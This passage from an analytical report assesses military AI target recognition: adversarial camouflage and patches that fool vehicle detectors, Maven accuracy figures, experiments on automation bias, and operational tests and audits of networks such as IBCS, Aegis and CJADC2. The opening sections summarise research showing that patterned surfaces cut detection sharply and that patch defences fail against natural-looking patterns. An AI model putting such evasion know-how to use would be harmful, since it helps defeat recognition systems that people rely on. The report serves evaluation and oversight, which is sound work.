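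The researchers then used image-editing models to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. This raised mAP on real camouflaged vehicles by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. For the multi-sensor covers, it raised mAP by 4.4 points, but only after the researchers adapted the editing model with real examples. Drawing black bars over the training pictures helped less, so the realism of the artificial camouflage mattered. The test set had only 303 camouflaged images, all collected from the web. It does not measure how well the method would work from a drone several kilometres away.

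Researchers can also design surface patterns to mislead recognition software. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that altered vehicle surfaces reduced average precision by at least 47.1% and accuracy in judging whether an image contained a vehicle by 54.5%. Detection confidence also fell in photographs of physical models. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports that patterned patches on vehicles sharply reduced detection from the air. Plain control patches generally reduced detection much less, so most of the effect came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the vehicle.

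Defences against adversarial patches are hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tests 11 of them against 13 kinds of patch attack on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images. Some defences find the patch and remove it from the image before recognition. The study found that success at finding patches is a poor measure of a defence, because its purpose is to let the detector recognise the object. The defences were particularly weak against patches with natural-looking patterns.

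Even a large benchmark contains a fixed set of patterns. In a war, an opponent can see which vehicles survive and copy their patterns, while the defender's software may go weeks without retraining. A defence may stop every one of the older patterns in a test set, but its score does not predict how long a new opponent would take to get round it.

A decoy can mislead a force even when its recognition software works correctly. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in 2020, American soldiers and Marines used satellite images and an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Finding it was a success because it stood in for a real tank, but in a war the same detection could lead a force to waste a missile and reveal its firing position. A second kind of sensor may expose a decoy, unless its makers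 have also imitated the heat and radar echo of a real tank. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) raises the possibility of replacing physical decoys with fabricated pictures of rocket launchers at chosen places.

### Maven's scores and the comparison with analysts

The best-known public accuracy figures for software in military use come from Project Maven, and they vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy one week into the first combat trials. Lawfare, drawing on Manson's account of the project, says special operations troops in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it, though more than half of its detections were still wrong. The two figures may measure different things in different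 places.

In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data in which Maven was correct roughly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times was still quoting these numbers during the 2026 war with Iran. It gives no figure for analysts in bad weather, so the gap between people and software could be wider or narrower in those conditions. It also gives no false-alarm rate.

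Maven now has several times as many users as it did then, and researchers have better general models and ways of training for camouflage. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* now describes the software as telling objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". The 60% score is therefore weak evidence about today's software, but no newer comparable score appears to be public.

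Supporters can reply that software can be useful without outperforming a rested analyst who has plenty of time. Labelling images is tedious, and Trajectory Magazine argues that automating it reduces errors from fatigue and frees people for harder work. A study committee of the US National Academies expected users to compare a system's performance with AI to its performance before AI was added.

The reply is strong when there are too many images for people to examine. Suppose 100 enemy vehicles appear in a day's images and analysts have time to search a tenth of them. If they find 84% of the vehicles in the images they search, they find about eight. Software that searches every image and finds 60% of the vehicles flags 60, and if analysts correctly confirm 84% of those, about 50 reach the map. If the software finds only 30%, about 25 do. This assumes that analysts also have time to check the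 false alarms, and the published figures do not include how many there are.

When analysts can examine every image themselves, the benefit of adding software depends on whether it misses the same things they do. If their misses are independent, adding the software raises the number found from 84 to about 94. If the software finds only vehicles that the analysts would have found, it adds nothing. According to Lawfare, Maven detected a person hiding in bushes during a live American raid whom all the human screeners had missed, so it finds at least some things that people don't. Camouflage may fool both people and software. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged, though this is his estimate rather than a test result.

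Recognition software can draw an analyst's attention away from everything it has not flagged. The tests above show that its misses cluster in unfamiliar places, at new angles and among vehicles that somebody has tried to hide, which makes them more harmful than random misses would be. An analyst who searches only where the software points may never look at the vehicles an enemy most wants to protect. Experiments with people are needed to establish whether analysts actually work that way.

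A correct label is also only one part of a decision to attack. Recognition tests measure whether a bounding box contains a truck, but not whose truck it is, who is standing next to it or whether it is worth attacking. In the STORE test, tanks and family cars belonged to the same class, "vehicle", so an operator would still have had to tell them apart even if the detector had scored perfectly.

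## Experiments on people working with machine identifications

Armed forces usually guard against errors in recognition software by having a person approve its labels, which works only if that person notices the errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of *commission*, in which people accept wrong advice, and errors of *omission*, in which they miss something because the machine did not flag it. People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice, which researchers call *disuse* or *algorithm aversion*.

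Experiments can show what causes these mistakes. Researchers randomly assign which advice each person gets and when it is wrong, so if people do worse with one kind of advice than with another, the advice is very probably the reason. But the participants in these experiments were not in danger or under orders to fire, and most were students or members of the public.

### Early tests of aids for soldiers

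In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) started from earlier findings that people rely on automated aids too much (misuse) and too little (disuse). *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* describes an experiment that measured both. Ninety-one college students looked at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and judged whether each contained camouflaged soldiers. They worked with or without an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The misuse rate was 0.27 and the disuse rate 0.13, and misuse was more common at all three levels of reliability. Although the title refers to combat identification, the students only had to find soldiers, not tell friends from enemies.

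Other aids mark friends directly. A device on the rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it, much as IFF works for aircraft. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve soldiers had to decide quickly whether to fire at friendly or threat targets, while how well they could see and how reliable the device was varied. Neither had a statistically significant effect on how many threats they missed, though twelve soldiers are too few to rule out a moderate one. Unexpectedly, using the device did not slow them down appreciably.

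Telling people how accurate an aid is changes how much they rely on it, even when the figure is false. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments in which participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person and could see a program's answer. In one, participants were told different accuracy figures for a program whose accuracy stayed the same, and they followed its answers more when the figure was high. In the other, participants were given no figure but still tended to adjust to the program's actual accuracy. An accuracy figure of 99% measured on desert images could therefore make analysts trust a program more in a snowy forest, where they should be more cautious.

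### Random advice in a simulated drone strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested what people do when a machine contradicts them and they cannot check who is right. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which it had carried. After a robot gave its own answer, participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot's answers were random, so it contradicted people half the time whether they were right or wrong.

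In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot contradicted them. Their accuracy had been 72% but was 54% in those cases. In the second experiment, run online, the 423 participants reversed their identification in 67% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Decisions about firing changed about as often as identifications.

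The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it on a screen. When the answer appeared only in a text box, people reversed their own answers in 65% of cases, compared with 68% and 69% for two versions that talked. Plain text on a military display could therefore be nearly as persuasive as a machine that talks.

Participants were more likely to keep their first answer when it was right, and more likely to keep "civilian" than "enemy". Those who deferred to the robot had been less sure of their first answer, and in the second experiment participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to a machine they believed to be better was not unreasonable, since nobody told them which answers were right and the image in front of them held no clue.

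The result therefore applies best to people who must approve a label without seeing the evidence for it, such as an officer who receives a red symbol over a data link. It applies less well to an analyst who can study the picture. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats.

### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

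Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, taught about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to tell their own military's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as wing and tail shape. This training gave participants a way to check the advice they later received. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then offered an answer, and participants could change theirs. They were told that the adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through them. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

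Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted them about half the time. Assuming they rarely changed an answer the adviser had confirmed, they switched in a little under half of the disagreements. With AI advice, participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds and about 1.7 points more often when the AI was described as well tested.

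People with moderate experience and knowledge of AI switched to AI advice most often, 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little. But half the advice was right, so switching was often correct. Participants averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, when guessing would have scored 50%, so many could not reliably catch an adviser's errors.

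Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer from what they saw, cadets switched to the AI's advice about 8% of the time when it was wrong, and civilians about 18%.

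These percentages understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they include rounds where the participant had already given the wrong answer and had no reason to switch. If both groups were as accurate before receiving wrong advice as they were during practice (77% for cadets, 52% for civilians), cadets switched away from about 11% of their correct answers after wrong advice, and civilians from about 35%.

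Military education may explain the gap, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove it. The two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets all attended one American academy while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets were also better at the task, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the description said that the adviser had been extensively tested. The researchers regard this as well-calibrated trust, but advice with that description was right no more often than other advice in the experiment, so the cadets were responding to a claim that didn't help them. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is poor evidence of distrust because it appears to include people who already agreed with the advice.

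### Trained personnel and long searches

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty personnel with formal training in searching sonar scans of the seabed for dangerous objects. Participants did this task in four sessions over 24 hours without sleep. In one session they searched unaided. In the other three, software circled possible targets, and participants accepted or rejected each circle and rated their confidence in each object they reported. The researchers designed the software to perform like equipment now in service, including its false alarms, but its exact accuracy is secret.

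The circles did not help. While still rested, participants found 79% of the main targets with or without them. Depending on the session, they accepted 21% to 27% of the false circles and rejected 17% to 22% of the correct ones. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* notes that highlighting targets helped people detect them in earlier studies, so the benefit may depend on the task and on how many false alarms the software produces.

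This experiment is relevant to the concern that analysts search only the areas the software marks. The software had circled a high proportion of the main targets. Participants rejected about a fifth of the correct circles and missed a similar share of the targets. Many of the missed targets may therefore have been correctly marked, in which case disuse was a bigger problem here than neglect of unmarked areas. But the overall detection rate combines marked and unmarked targets, so it does not show how many of the missed targets were marked. The cadet experiment could not measure errors of omission because participants could revise their answers only after receiving advice.

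After a night without sleep, participants still found 78% of the targets. They finished in 73 minutes on average, compared with 103 when rested. Their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and their confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. Commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object, so tired operators could mislead them even if they detect as much as before. Nobody searched without the software while exhausted, so the experiment does not show whether the software prevented a drop in detection.

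The order of a list can also influence trained people. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test with fingerprint examiners, who normally receive possible matches ranked by similarity. The researchers secretly shuffled the list, and examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared to be the software's best match. Similarly, a crew using a threat ranking might look most closely at an airliner ranked first by mistake. The closer look helps if the crew is checking the label, but it leaves less time for contacts lower on the list.

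### Trusting the machine too little

Frequent false alarms make people less responsive. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated drone, in which operators responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts from a system that often gave false ones. Axelsson had expected the same of computer security staff. Obvious mistakes are particularly damaging to trust. In another experiment cited by Smith and colleagues, people lost trust in an aid that failed on easily visible targets, even though it was perfect on the difficult ones. Recognition software sometimes makes mistakes that look absurd to a person, such as labelling a tank "boat", and analysts who have seen a few of these may ignore the software when they most need help.

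Rejecting a correct machine identification can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

People also seem to trust machines less on moral questions than on factual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military settings, a robot advised some participants and a person advised others. Those advised by the robot often doubted its moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and another found it useful for intelligence but not particularly for advice. None described following it blindly, though people may defer more than they admit. This scepticism may do little to protect against a wrong identification, because a label such as "rocket launcher" looks like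 a statement of fact even when someone's life depends on it.

### Language models

A randomised trial with physicians suggests that the problem extends to language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that the physicians, despite their professional training, showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when they used an advanced language model, even when the model was wrong. No comparable experiment with military staff appears to be public, although the Maven Smart System (MSS) already includes language models.

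Overreliance is also harder to measure with these models. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) attributes this to their conversational form, complex answers and the range of tasks they perform. A label on a vehicle is right or wrong, and an experimenter can count how often people accept the wrong ones. A summary may describe four vehicles correctly, count a fifth twice and add a guess about the enemy's plans. A reader may correct the count and still accept the guess, so the experimenter has to check which claims affected the decision.

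### Danger, orders and rare errors

Real stakes could change these results in either direction. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, which describes another set of face-matching experiments, reports that performance fell steeply whenever the software was wrong. It also notes that mistakes had no consequences for the participants, who may have agreed with the software because they had little reason to look closely. An officer whose mistake could kill a family might be more careful, but might also have less time, more noise and a missile on the way. The drone simulation did not include that kind of stress.

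In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong half the time, far more often than anyone would accept from software in service. This probably makes people more suspicious, if they notice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software could therefore make people worse at catching the errors that remain. Fewer errors may still get through overall, because the software makes fewer, but a 99% approval rate would be weak evidence that people are checking the identifications.

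Operators with no bias of their own can still act on a wrong label if their unit's orders or procedures require them to trust the software more than its accuracy justifies. Most of the experiments tested one person at a time, and none placed a participant under a superior who wanted a quick answer. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing the effect of such procedures in laboratory experiments with teams.

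### Making a first judgement without the machine

Many proposed remedies for overreliance try to make people consider the evidence for themselves or show them how certain the machine is, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The most direct way to make people consider the evidence is to withhold the machine's answer until they have given their own. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures to make people think more analytically reduced overreliance.

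Kokje and colleagues tested this procedure on face matching with 86 civilians. The software was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants judged some pairs with no advice and some with the software's answer on the screen from the start. For the rest, they first answered alone. If the software's answer differed from theirs, they then saw it and could change their own. The following table converts the published percentages into errors per 1,000 pairs.

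| | Software alone | Answer shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejects a correct answer | – | 56 | 40 |
| Person sees a wrong answer and accepts it | – | 21 | 9 |
| Person makes the same mistake as the software and gets no warning | – | – | 19 |
| Total errors | 75 | 77 | 68 |

When the software's answer appeared from the start, people caught 54 of its 75 errors but introduced 56 of their own by rejecting correct answers. They therefore did no better than the software alone, although they did better with its advice than without it. When software is accurate, even a modest tendency to reject its answers adds many errors, because most of those answers are correct.

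People were more willing to keep their own answer when they gave it before seeing the software's. When the software wrongly contradicted a correct answer, they kept theirs in 84% of cases. But in about a quarter of the cases where the software was wrong, the person had independently made the same mistake, so the two answers did not conflict. As a result, people caught only 47 of the 75 errors, fewer than when they saw the software's answer from the start. The total number of errors was lower when people answered first, but the difference between the two procedures was not statistically significant.

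The procedure would work best in targeting if people and software made different mistakes. Good camouflage or a realistic decoy may fool both, and their agreement would then look like confirmation. The procedure also requires a person to examine every image fully before the software can help. A reviewer with three minutes per target might have time for that, but an air-defence crew with a missile 83 seconds away might not.

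In another of their experiments, 80 participants could ask for the software's answer. They did so in 27% of the rounds where they had the choice. Overall accuracy was no better than when the answer was always visible. People tended to ask when they were unsure, and they then followed the advice more readily, even when it was wrong.

### Showing confidence and evidence

A third experiment added a score for how similar the two faces were. The 77 participants always saw the software's answer, and in some rounds they could also ask for the score. They asked for it in 13% of those rounds, apparently when they doubted the answer. The score did not improve overall performance. When the software was right, people who asked for the score were more likely to reject its answer than those who did not. Three earlier studies also found that similarity scores did not make people less likely to accept wrong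 advice.

However, the score was a rescaled distance between two faces, not the probability that the answer was right, and participants learned only that a score above 60% counted as a match. The result is therefore a warning against displaying a raw number. It does not show whether people would make better use of a calibrated probability, such as "labels like this one are right seven times in ten".

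In the research that Kokje and colleagues review, explanations sometimes improved performance, sometimes had no effect and sometimes increased overreliance, because people trusted the software more simply for having given an explanation. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the output independently. An analyst can do that if they can open the original image, see when the sensor recorded it and compare it with data from a second sensor. A written explanation that mentions a vehicle's "curved hull" gives the analyst less to check.

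Most of this research concerns aids that assess a situation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* notes that far less of it covers aids that also recommend an action. Findings about labels may therefore not apply to software that recommends a weapon for a target.

### Training and workload

None of these experiments tested training people on a machine's failures. In one face-matching study that Kokje and colleagues review, participants learned after each round whether they had been right, and repeated experience of correct advice made them rely on the software more. Such training might be needed because exercises in which the software nearly always works could have the same effect on operators. Instructors could add known errors to the exercises, especially ones that people can detect from the evidence on the screen, and then measure whether operators catch more errors of a kind they have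 not practised. Telling people to be careful may achieve little, since participants in the same study took the software's judgements into account even when told to ignore them.

The evidence for limiting workload is also indirect. People switched to AI advice more often in the harder aircraft rounds, but those rounds had both less time and more hidden features, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The sonar study varied how long people had been awake and kept the task roughly the same. Neither study compared reviewers given different numbers of targets, such as ten an hour and a hundred an hour. That would be the most useful test for a headquarters deciding how many machine-generated targets one person may approve.

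## Exercises, operational tests and audits of whole networks

Exercises and operational tests can expose faults that appear only when a crew and a network work together, such as a correct identification that reaches the firing unit too late. They involve soldiers or sailors working real radars, radios and software, whereas recognition tests have no crew and laboratory experiments have almost no network. But exercises and operational tests are expensive and infrequent, and the organisations that run them often want the system to succeed.

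### Scarlet Dragon

The best-known result for the Maven Smart System (MSS) is that about 20 people using it matched a targeting cell of some 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The result appears in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The study concerns Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in late 2020 and had run at least ten times when Army Times reported on it.

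In these exercises soldiers practise every step of a strike: they find possible targets, identify and locate them, rule out those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign them to firing units and shoot. They start with simple simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets. The corps timed the exercises to fit a 90-day software development cycle. Engineers from the companies sat beside the soldiers, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them. This arrangement helps engineers improve the software because it reveals faults quickly, but it is a poor way to evaluate the software independently.

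Probasco writes that the corps matched the "performance" of the 2003 cell, which handled urgent targets and is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history. The study does not define performance or give the number of targets, time per target or error rate for either cell. It also does not indicate that anyone counted wrong identifications. Since the passage is about productivity, "matched" probably refers to how many targets the cells handled or how quickly they handled them.

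The two staff figures may not be comparable either. Probasco counts roughly 20 people in the corps's cell, but writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. If the larger figure includes supporting staff, a fair comparison would add to the corps's 20 the engineers, data suppliers and imagery specialists who kept MSS running. The 2003 cell also worked in wartime, against an enemy trying to hide.

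The study examined how the Pentagon could develop and buy software well, and was not meant to measure accuracy. Probasco left out operational details because MSS was in use. The researchers interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. Most of those people had reason to want MSS to look good. CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the work presented at its August 2024 conference as "a joint project" with the corps, so CSET was not entirely an outside observer.

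Probasco reports some evidence on correctness, though without numbers. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and developers worked with them to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Users could therefore catch at least some failures, but this evidence doesn't show how many they missed. The programme hired a company, MORSE, to test the software continuously, so it may well have error rates internally.

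### Speed and correctness

Other published results from these experiments also measure speed or volume. Officials of the 18th Airborne Corps told GAO that its targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation, and that more advanced AI might raise this to 5,000. US Central Command reported a tenfold rise in the targets it could identify and act on in 24 hours. It credited tools from the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which the Pentagon's digital and AI office runs about every three months. Unlike GAO, the organisations that supplied these figures have a stake in the programmes.

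Suppose a cell of 20 people spends eight hours a day processing targets. At 55 targets a day, it has almost three hours of staff time for each. At 5,000, it has just under two minutes. Army leaders hope for 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target, which would leave the cell 72 seconds of staff time for each.

Errors also increase with volume. If 2% of targets were misidentified at either pace, the number of errors would rise from about one a day to 100. To keep the number at one, the cell would have to cut its error rate about 90-fold.

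Faster work can reduce some errors. Probasco describes the process without MSS as manual and open to error at every step, from collecting data to granting permission, so MSS should prevent some copying errors. A strike ten minutes after a detection is also less likely than a later one to hit a vehicle that has replaced the original. But if the software labels a truck as a launcher, faster work doesn't correct the label, and the firing unit receives it sooner.

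### The operational test of IBCS

Air-defence networks go through more formal trials. The services' test agencies conduct them, and the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) approves the plans, observes the trials and reports to Congress. DOT&E neither buys nor uses the equipment, so it has less reason to favour a good result. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the latest test of the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). The Army began that test in June 2025 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and the result was to inform decisions on issuing the system to Patriot battalions and on its planned deployments abroad.

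The plan called for soldiers to face simulated attacks fed into real hardware and software, then direct the network against live aircraft over a sustained period, and finally fire at a target. Security testers would first look for weaknesses with the developers' cooperation and then attack the network as an enemy would. Another trial would combine cyber attack with electronic warfare while aircraft were flying.

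Problems with the tools meant to create a realistic attack delayed the start of the simulation, and the Army could not fully resolve them. It planned to repeat the simulation in early 2026. DOT&E postponed its judgement until then and planned to put its conclusions on effectiveness, reliability and resistance to cyber attack in a classified report. Simulated attacks matter a great deal for testing identification, because an army cannot fly hundreds of missiles, airliners and friendly fighters over New Mexico at once.

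The Army has been more open about the live firing. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) reports that an air-defence battalion used IBCS against two manoeuvring cruise missiles on 2 October 2025. Pierce, writing for the Army, calls the firing the "culmination" of the operational test, although DOT&E was still waiting for the repeated simulation.

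Northrop Grumman, which makes IBCS, reported in a release published by ASDNews that the system had succeeded in all 32 of its flight tests since 2015. In one of them, in August 2025, the network and a new Army radar tracked and classified a target standing in for an aircraft or cruise missile, and a Patriot interceptor destroyed it. This is evidence that the parts work together. However, even if the 32 tests were independent and equally difficult, the results would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9%.

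The count also gives no false-hostile rate. To show with 95% confidence that a network mislabels fewer than 1 in 10,000 friendly aircraft, testers would need about 30,000 independent observations with no mistakes. With 30 friendly flights a day and ten units identifying each one, that would take 100 days. In practice it would take longer, because units that share data also share errors, so their observations are not fully independent. Live tests can reveal a bad network but can hardly prove that a very good one is good enough, so the faulty simulation was a serious setback.

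DOT&E's April 2025 assessment of the new radar is also classified, and the office planned another classified report to inform the radar's delivery to Guam.

### Tests at sea

The Navy's operational test force tested Aegis and the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) together in March 2025. The cruiser USS Chosin tracked targets while sharing radar data with the destroyer USS Mustin. DOT&E, which observed the exercises, reported performance problems in both systems. The public account does not specify whether ships lost, duplicated or mislabeled tracks. Faults in the cruiser's hull, machinery and electrical equipment then cut the test short.

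DOT&E judged a recent version of the Aegis software, Capability Package 22-1, not operationally suitable because of low reliability and availability. Tests of related versions continued to show unreliable hardware and unstable software in the display system and the SPY-1 radar. If a display fails during an attack, its operator can't see the tracks or their labels, so a correct identification elsewhere in the computer is of little use.

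How well that Aegis version performs its missions is classified. For several other versions of Aegis and CEC, DOT&E did not have enough data to judge their effectiveness or resistance to cyber attack. The cyber assessment of CEC on Zumwalt-class destroyers is complete but classified.

Part of the delay comes from the limited availability of ships. The Navy planned to test CEC aboard the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford in the 2025 fiscal year, but unplanned maintenance and other demands on the ship prevented it. CEC reached full operational capability in 2005. The Navy now expects to finish testing the existing versions in 2028, by which time it plans to be testing their replacement. A crew may therefore rely on a shared picture for years before the Navy finishes testing the version on its ship.

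According to DOT&E, the wider missile-defence network has shown that it can protect several regions against small numbers of medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles and representative raids by shorter-range ones. The first challenge DOT&E lists is the need for more realistic threats in its tests. Performance against ballistic missiles reveals little about identifying aircraft, because no friendly airliners fly among the missiles on similar paths.

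### The audit of CJADC2

An audit can examine questions that a test range cannot, such as whether anyone is responsible for making separate networks work together. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not decided which existing systems would contribute to joint command and control. For its April 2025 audit of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), GAO interviewed officials from the services and all 11 combatant commands.

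The Pentagon originally promised to connect every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely see this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 the team coordinating CJADC2 issued a document listing 12 functions CJADC2 systems should perform, including tracking targets over time and across domains. GAO considered this an improvement but found that neither the document nor the team's earlier strategies and plans gave the services a framework for deciding what to buy or a way to measure progress. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2, for which the Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion in fiscal year 2025.

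The commands were building largely separate systems for sharing data. Commands that ran successful experiments had no established way to pass on what they learned, so others risked solving the same problems again. Officials from several organisations also worried about becoming dependent on one contractor's AI software, which the digital and AI office was using in its experiments.

Restrictive data rules affect identification more directly. Once someone marks information as closed to foreigners, others find it hard to remove the marking, even when sharing would serve US interests. Agreements between allies can also limit sharing. If Australia and Japan each share data with the United States but not with each other, the three cannot use the same data-sharing network. An aircraft that one ally has identified as friendly could then remain unknown on another's display.

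GAO asked for the missing framework, a way to share lessons and a plan to deal with the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations and partly with the first, arguing that its process for managing groups of related programmes would provide the necessary information once it matured. GAO still listed all three as open in July 2026. By then, the Pentagon had made AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of CJADC2, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

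The audit is strong evidence about management but weak evidence about accuracy, because GAO did not measure how often any of these systems misidentified an object. Without common measures, two commands could both report success while counting different things.

### The warning about Next Generation C2

Poor security can also corrupt identification, since an intruder who can edit a track can change its label. In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer called the Next Generation Command and Control prototype "very high risk" in an internal memo, which Reuters reported the following month. The prototype was being built by a team that included Palantir and Microsoft and was led by the weapons company Anduril.

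According to the memo, any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need. The system did not log what users did, and it ran third-party applications that the Army had not checked for security, one of which had 25 serious flaws in its code. The warning is more credible than praise from the same source would be, because it came from within the service buying the system.

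The Army's chief information officer said the memo was part of a process for finding and mitigating vulnerabilities. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Early prototypes often have such flaws, and reviews are meant to find them before wider use. But these assurances came from the Army, which is buying the system, and Anduril, which is building it, and DOT&E's annual report has no chapter on either this prototype or MSS.

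The missing logs would matter even without an intrusion. After a mistaken attack, investigators need to know who assigned the label, who saw it and whether anybody questioned it. Testers need the same records to learn how people use the software.

### What a good test would record

Testers first need a record of every object's true identity that is independent of the network under test. Each aircraft or vehicle can carry a satellite-navigation recorder, and testers can compare the recorded path with the tracks and labels on every unit's display. DOT&E has asked for better tools to reconstruct this "ground truth" on test ranges, including receivers that capture the radar, radio and jamming signals during a test.

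The test also needs objects that the network should not attack. If every unknown contact is a target, a crew that labels everything hostile gets a perfect score. A useful air-defence trial would include airliners off their usual routes, friendly aircraft with broken transponders, and jamming. A ground trial would include civilian trucks and vehicle types that both sides use. Testers would report false hostiles and missed threats separately, with the number of objects of each kind in the trial.

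They should also record each time a person overrides the software and whether the person was right. In this invented example, two crews each receive 1,000 labels, of which 950 are correct.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 940 | 905 |
| Correct labels rejected | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 40 | 5 |
| Total overrides | 50 | 50 |
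| Errors after human review | 20 | 90 |

Both crews override the software 5% of the time, but that rate alone does not show whether a crew is reviewing labels carefully or guessing. If the crews correct every wrong label they reject, crew A removes more than half of the software's errors, while crew B nearly doubles them.

Testers should then repeat the same scenario with a delayed data link, a lost radar or no satellite navigation, changing one condition at a time. When a link fails, a network that otherwise labels objects well may keep showing old positions without marking them as old. Testers should therefore record the age of the data on each display and how long the crew took to notice the fault. DOT&E also wants to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and surveys are often the only way to do so.

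### Testing capacity in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. He said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The office's annual report mentions "recent T&E workforce reductions" without giving figures, and announces a study of which skills the Pentagon's testers now lack. It also notes that testing AI-enabled systems requires more expertise in software integration and data analysis.

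DOT&E still oversaw 173 systems at the end of September 2025, and it published 43 reports that fiscal year. It assessed 26 test programmes and judged 16 of them fully adequate, a share similar to that of the previous nine years. Most of that year's testing was planned before the cuts, so this share is weak, early evidence of their effect.

Equipment is also in short supply. The Army no longer has its own fighter aircraft to act as the enemy in tests of tracking and identification, and must borrow them from the other services. The Pentagon ended funding for a detailed simulation of the whole missile-defence system in the 2024 fiscal year, though DOT&E still considers it necessary. However, Congress provided $530 million in the 2025 fiscal year towards replacing two ageing ships that record missile tests.

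DOT&E also plans to use more data from contractors' tests and from early use in the field. Such data could supply the tens of thousands of observations that a few weeks of range testing cannot. But contractors have an interest in which failures get recorded, and units in the field seldom know the true identity of everything they track.

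## Accident inquiries: aircraft mistaken for threats

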